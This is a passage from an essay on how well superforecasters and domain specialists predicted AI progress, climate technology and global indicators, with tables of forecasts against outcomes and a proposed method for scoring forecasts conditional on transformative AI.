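| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

If these four results had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 3 in 100,000 by the superforecasters' estimates. But the same advance in language models was behind all of them, so the superforecasters made something closer to one large mistake than four separate ones.

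Both groups made the opposite mistake on climate technology, where they expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median specialist 0.60 million.

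In all six cases, the superforecasters expected less change than the specialists. This made their forecasts more accurate than the specialists' when a technology fell short of expectations, but less accurate when it advanced rapidly. Their poor results on AI may therefore come not only from knowing less about AI, but also from the same caution that makes their forecasts more accurate elsewhere.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat the two simple rules of assuming no change and extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy but still did not beat extending the trend.

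Superforecasters were also too cautious about AI in other exercises. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an experiment, run by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt from 2021 to 2023, in which superforecasters underestimated scores on AI tests by the widest margin. Machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters kept underestimating the scores.

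Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found a similar ranking for the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Some of these forecasts come from the monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and the public described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Most forecasters thought that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person three hours, a level it reached in April.

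Expertise in AI did not guarantee accurate forecasts. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers were asked when AI would solve an open mathematics problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

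There is at least one exception. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that, as a group, participants in its survey for 2025 were about right on AI tests but underestimated AI companies' revenue. They had chosen to fill in a survey about AI, so they probably followed it closely, and they were forecasting only a year ahead.

### Emissions, warheads and computers

In 2022, Metaculus began collecting forecasts of 30 global measures published by Our World in Data. The forecasts were for 2023, 2025, 2032, 2052 and 2122. About 20 professional forecasters, drawn from the most accurate 2% on Metaculus, answered 20 of the questions. The table compares some of their median forecasts for 2025 with what happened. The outcomes come from the Global Carbon Project (whose figure is a projection for the full year), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Our World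 in Data, the V-Dem Institute, the TOP500 list of supercomputers and Epoch AI.

| Measure | Forecast for 2025 | Outcome | Forecast ÷ outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide emissions | 38.1 billion tonnes | 38.1 billion tonnes | 1.0 |
| Nuclear warheads in military stockpiles | 9,520 | About 9,610 | 0.99 |
| Objects launched into space | 4,300 | 4,510 | 0.95 |
| People living in liberal democracies | 1.0 billion | 0.6 billion | 1.7 |
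| Fastest supercomputer, calculations per second | 4.1 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 1.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 2.3 |
| Largest AI training run, total calculations | 2.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> | About 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 0.06 |

The forecasters overestimated the growth of supercomputers on the TOP500 list because they expected the race for AI to bring more money into supercomputing. Companies instead spent the money on their own AI data centres, most of which don't appear on the list. The forecasters greatly underestimated growth in the computation used in the largest training runs, which they expected to double about every ten months.

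Participants in the 2022 tournament were even more cautious about spending on such runs. According to *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, superforecasters expected spending to grow by 6–11% a year, while Epoch AI's range was 34–91%. Over ten years, spending would grow 2.8-fold at 11% a year and 19-fold at 34%. But raising every forecast about computers to correct these errors would have made the supercomputer forecast even worse.

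The forecast of democracy had the largest error of the political forecasts. Most of that error came from V-Dem's decision to stop classing the United States, with its 340 million people, as a liberal democracy. A better forecast of AI would hardly have helped anyone predict that decision.

### Whether missing AI spoiled the other forecasts

The Metaculus forecasters underestimated the largest AI training run 17-fold but predicted carbon emissions almost exactly, because AI was still small compared with the world economy. AI data centres used roughly 150 TWh of electricity in 2025. At the world's average emissions per unit of electricity, that caused about 0.07 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 0.2% of the total, so predicting emissions accurately did not require knowing anything about AI.

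Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and none have appeared. But their errors about AI did extend to their forecasts of AI companies' revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two had already passed $100 billion a year by July.

These results fit every view of AI's importance, since even Davidson and Karnofsky expect dramatic effects only from AI far more capable than that of 2025. Only the forecasts for 2032 and later could help distinguish between the views, but many of the Metaculus forecasters had already factored AI into their answers on growth and poverty in 2052. If those answers turn out wrong, nobody will know whether the forecasters misjudged AI or the economy.

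### Scoring forecasts with and without AI

A fairer method would keep the two kinds of error apart from the start:

1. The organisers define transformative AI by what it can do, at what cost and by what date.
2. For each question about war, energy or growth, forecasters give both conditional forecasts, the chance that such AI arrives, and the full forecast.
3. When the answers are known, the organisers score the AI forecast, the full forecast and whichever conditional forecast applies, and publish each score separately.
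4. They average the scores within each subject before comparing subjects, and group closely related questions, so that one surprise in mathematics doesn't count four times.
5. They score the two simple rules, no change and the current trend, on the same questions.

For rare events, Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score, which is −ln(p) when an event with forecast probability p happens. On the Mathematical Olympiad question, the specialists' forecast of 8.6% gets a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters' 2.3% gets 0.95. A forecast of 0.1% would get 1.00, which is barely worse. The logarithmic scores for the same three forecasts are 2.5, 3.8 and 6.9, so the penalty for rating an event almost impossible is much larger when it then happens.

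The organisers could score the forecasts that assume no transformative AI as if they were complete. If the full forecasts were clearly more accurate on war, energy or growth, and by a wider margin at longer horizons, this would show that leaving AI out makes forecasts substantially worse. It would count against treating AI separately from wider trends.

The organisers could test whether it is better to forecast AI and other subjects separately or together by assigning people at random to two groups. In the first, specialists in each subject would give forecasts conditional on whether transformative AI arrives, AI specialists would estimate the chance that it does, and the organisers would combine the results. In the second, people would consider AI and the subject together and give a single number. If the second group were more accurate, forecasting separately would be leaving out something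 important, perhaps the ways in which a war or a credit crisis changes AI progress.

Small errors from leaving AI out of a forecast would be very hard to detect. In an earlier invented example, the chance of a war was 10% without transformative AI and 13% in the full forecast. Even if 13% were exactly right, it would take about 2,000 independent questions like this one for the expected gain in Brier score to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a real difference from chance. In the example about world growth above 10%, where the forecasts were 1% and 20.5%, about 70 questions would be enough. The whole 2022 tournament had 172 questions, many of them related, so its record can reveal only large errors of this kind.

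AI may make such tests easier to run. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. If AI systems become good at those too, they could forecast the answers to thousands of questions, first assuming transformative AI and then assuming none. There would still be few great-power wars to check those forecasts against.

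The next large set of tournament questions will have answers in 2030. They include the share of adults in rich countries who are working or looking for work, software's share of American GDP, and whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom will say this, and specialists gave 9%. If he does, and the labor force forecasts are badly wrong over the same years, that will be much stronger evidence than anything available in 2026 that failing to predict AI progress can make forecasts about other things wrong.

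The results may also help show whose longer-range forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the questions resolved so far and their views on the risks to humanity by 2100.
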